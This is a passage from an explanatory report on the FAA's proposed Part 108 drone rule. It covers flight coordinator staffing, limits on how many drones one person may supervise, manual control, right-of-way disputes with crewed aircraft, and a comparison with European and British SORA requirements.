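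The FAA's 2025 waiver to Wing allows up to 100 drones per pilot, but only if Wing also provides visual observers. Staffing estimates based on the waiver would also need to include those observers. For paid deliveries, the ratio depends on each company's own approvals, so one company's limit doesn't automatically apply to another.

### The supervisor and the flight coordinator

The FAA (2025) proposed Part 108 for drones flying at low altitude beyond visual line of sight, including delivery drones. According to the preamble, which DroneXL (2025) quotes, the rule would shift responsibility from individuals to organisations. The company would have to ensure its staff were competent, and the FAA would not issue pilot certificates for the work. The FAA's reason is that these drones depend on technology for safety and leave people less and less to do.

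Every operator except recreational ones would need an operations supervisor. According to the preamble, this person would have final authority over the safety and security of all the operator's drones, but wouldn't normally watch individual flights. Flight coordinators would do that job, which the Pilot Institute, a drone-training company, calls "tactical oversight". They may monitor several drones at once.

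A flight coordinator would need company training, a government security check and at least five hours' experience with the same make and model of drone in the previous 12 months, but no FAA medical or pilot certificate. Five hours gives very little practice with emergencies. A coordinator with 10 drones always in the air would supervise about 300 ten-minute flights in that time. If one flight in a thousand needed help, the coordinator would have a 74% chance of seeing no flight that needed it.

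The proposal limits staff to 14 hours on duty in a day and 50 in a week, with ten hours' rest before each shift and one day off a week. These limits should reduce fatigue, but a company could obey them and still leave one person at a screen for far too long, because attention can start to decline within the first hour of a quiet watch.

Part 108 would also restrict the controls, a requirement the FAA calls "simplified user interaction". A flight coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to give simple commands, such as a change of speed, height or heading, but could not steer with a joystick, throttle or pedals. The earlier helicopter example required only a command to descend, which these controls would allow.

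According to DroneXL, a company would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. If the FAA accepted instructions without that requirement, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. The operations supervisor would still be responsible for the flight, but might know nothing about it until something went wrong.

### Who would set the number

Section 108.210(b) of the proposal limits how many drones one person may supervise, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary. The section gives no fixed number, but a company must not assign a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions.

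Sources differ on who would make this judgement. Nilsson refers to standards that the FAA has approved, DroneXL says the manufacturer would decide, and FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* says the FAA would evaluate each plan to fly multiple drones individually. They could be describing parts of one process, in which the manufacturer sets a limit for its aircraft, the company decides what its staff can handle within that limit, and the FAA reviews the result.

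Under the proposal, according to an FAA fact sheet, manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry consensus standards and develop the operating limitations themselves. Wing, Zipline and Amazon design the drones they fly, so they would save money by setting a high limit on how many drones one person may supervise. Much would therefore depend on whether the standards required tests with people supervising a full fleet, and on what went wrong in those tests.

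The words "emergency conditions" are also open to interpretation. In the earlier storm example, the limit would be about five drones if managing an emergency means that the operator must help every one, but 50 might be acceptable if it is enough for the drones to land safely by themselves.

Limits that depend on the job make more sense than a fixed national limit, provided that companies have to show how they chose them. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce but would suit some jobs badly. Four aircraft, for example, may be too many for someone who has to command each one and answer the radio, and far too few for someone who only decides when to pause launches.

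The proposal does set fixed limits on fleets, which are easy to confuse with limits on how many drones one person may supervise. According to Nilsson, a company with a delivery permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing up to 55 pounds. It couldn't fly them over the two most densely populated of the FAA's five categories of area. Four full Wing nests would hold nearly 100 drones, and Amazon's 83-pound MK30 would be too heavy. Large delivery companies would therefore need the other kind of approval, an operating certificate, which involves more FAA oversight.

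### Should a person be able to steer?

Industry groups and numerous operators warned in public comments that the restriction on controls effectively rules out direct control by a pilot, according to a review by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Drone U, a drone-training company, accepts in its advice on commenting, *Part 108*, that automation should come first, but asks the FAA to let pilots or supervisors take manual control in degraded conditions.

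Their best argument is that a simple command still passes through the drone's software. If the software is wrong about the drone's position, "descend" or "return" may send it somewhere dangerous, while a pilot who can see the camera picture might steer it to an empty field. FleetScape's pilots took over by hand for this reason. People who inspect bridges or search for missing persons may also need to place a drone precisely where no one planned a route.

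The FAA has the stronger case for delivery fleets. A remote pilot can steer safely only with good live video, a fast link and recent practice, and someone supervising 50 drones may have none of these. While steering one drone, the operator would also neglect the other 49. Wing's operators work without joysticks or live video, so a right to take manual control would change little for them unless Wing changed its equipment and training.

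Manual control would be most useful if a company kept a few trained pilots in each control room and gave them a camera picture of the drone in trouble. The FAA could allow this as a backup without letting companies count on it to prevent collisions. A company would still have to show that its pilots could take over in time, and many failures would be over before the pilots had picked up the controls.

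### Aircraft that don't broadcast their position

Pilots of crewed aircraft object more strongly to the proposal's right-of-way changes. Today drones must give way to all crewed aircraft. *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, explains that Part 108 drones would still have to yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative. Drones would have to yield to other crewed aircraft only in certain places, such as near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that wasn't broadcasting would have to give way to the drone.

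But the pilot may not see the drone. DroneXL points out that crewed aircraft cannot receive the identification signals that drones broadcast. At the earlier example's closing speed of 92 m/s, a helicopter pilot who first spots a drone 500 metres ahead would have about five seconds to avoid it.

Pilots who work close to the ground are most at risk. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) says many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* says agricultural, firefighting and balloon pilots coordinated their comments with the association. Daleo reported in *FLYING* that the main US airline pilots' union also fears a higher risk to crewed aircraft. Police and other government aircraft may be exposed too because, according to DroneXL, most don't broadcast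 ADS-B when flying low.

AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. It objected that more than 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system to power ADS-B, and that alternative devices may be unavailable or too expensive when the rule takes effect. It also cited the two drones that hit the Tolleson crane as evidence that detect-and-avoid technology isn't mature. The crash is weak evidence about detecting aircraft, because a crane doesn't fly or broadcast a signal, but it shows that a drone can hit a large object missing from its operator's map.

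Supporters think the proposal is cautious enough. Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in a comment to the FAA that it has "strong safety margins and notable redundancy". Requiring every drone to detect silent aircraft would add cost and weight, and the camera system described earlier would detect a helicopter only about eight seconds before the drone and helicopter met.

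That is too little time for a remote operator, so this dispute is mostly about whether the drone or the pilot of the crewed aircraft must avoid the collision. AOPA's position is more convincing where low-flying aircraft are common, because a drone can carry a sensor to monitor the airspace continuously, whereas a crop-duster pilot also has to watch for wires and trees. But a legal right of way won't protect the pilot unless the drone's sensor detects the aircraft early enough for the drone to avoid it.

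### Where the proposal stands

Part 108 was not yet law in early December 2026. Congress had told the FAA to issue the final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the rule since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the deadline, and the review was still under way the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

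The final rule could differ from the proposal. In January 2026, the FAA reopened comments on right of way and on the devices that crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. The FAA has previously changed drone rules after receiving comments. For example, according to DroneXL, it dropped a plan to make drones report their identity over a network.

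The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. DLA Piper reports that industry associations found no clear way for current holders to move to Part 108 and asked for a streamlined route that recognises holders' safety records.

### What Europe and Britain ask for

The European Union sets no fixed number of delivery drones per supervisor. A company usually submits a risk assessment to its national authority when it applies for permission to fly, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adopted its own version of SORA in 2025.

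SORA first assesses the risk that the drone will hit someone on the ground and the risk that it will meet a crewed aircraft. The company can lower these risks, for instance by flying over fewer people or avoiding busy airspace. The remaining risks together determine the operation's level on a scale from I to VI. Higher levels require safer equipment and procedures, and stronger evidence that they work.

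| Subject | Proposed US Part 108 | SORA |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per person | As many as the person can manage safely, including in an emergency | As many as the company can justify for the operation it describes |
| Interface | Simple commands, without joysticks | Clear displays and controls that don't confuse or unreasonably tire the crew |
| Training | Chosen by the company, plus five hours' recent experience | Matched to the operation, with independent checks at higher risk levels |
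| Evidence about people | Depends largely on the standards the FAA accepts | An evaluation of how well the interface suits the job, except at the lowest level |

SORA is more explicit than Part 108 about the evidence required on human performance. At low risk levels, a company can evaluate its interface by analysis or inspection. At medium levels it needs demonstrations or simulations, and at the highest an independent body must witness them. A company proposing one operator for 50 drones should therefore test its interface with 50 drones, since a good result with five would be weak evidence that the interface works with 50.

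SORA also sets time limits for avoiding crewed aircraft. Where it requires medium performance, the operator's tools must let them decide within five seconds of seeing an indication of traffic, and the drone must start to obey a command within three seconds. In NASA's fastest tests, pilots took about seven seconds on average to send their first command, although that included the time to enter it. An operator already dealing with a problem on another drone would probably miss the five-second limit.

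The lower standard allows a drone up to five seconds to respond to the command and up to a minute to descend to a safe height. At the closing speed in the helicopter example, a drone that took the full time would need the command when the helicopter was still 6 kilometres away. The operator would also need time to decide, so a company could meet both limits and still need a much earlier alert than the one in the example.

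The British system keeps a more traditional role for the pilot than Part 108 does. Under the CAA's version of SORA, remote pilots need a certificate at a level that matches the operation. This gives the regulator an independent check on basic competence, but the regulator can't tell from a certificate whether a pilot will notice a fault that triggers no alert in one of 50 drones after three uneventful hours.

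SORA's evaluation of the interface has the same weakness. It sets no limit on the share of faults that operators may miss, and a company could pass with a short demonstration by alert staff who knew they were being watched. A regulator could also ask for results from events planted during ordinary shifts, and reduce the number of drones each operator may supervise if operators missed too many.
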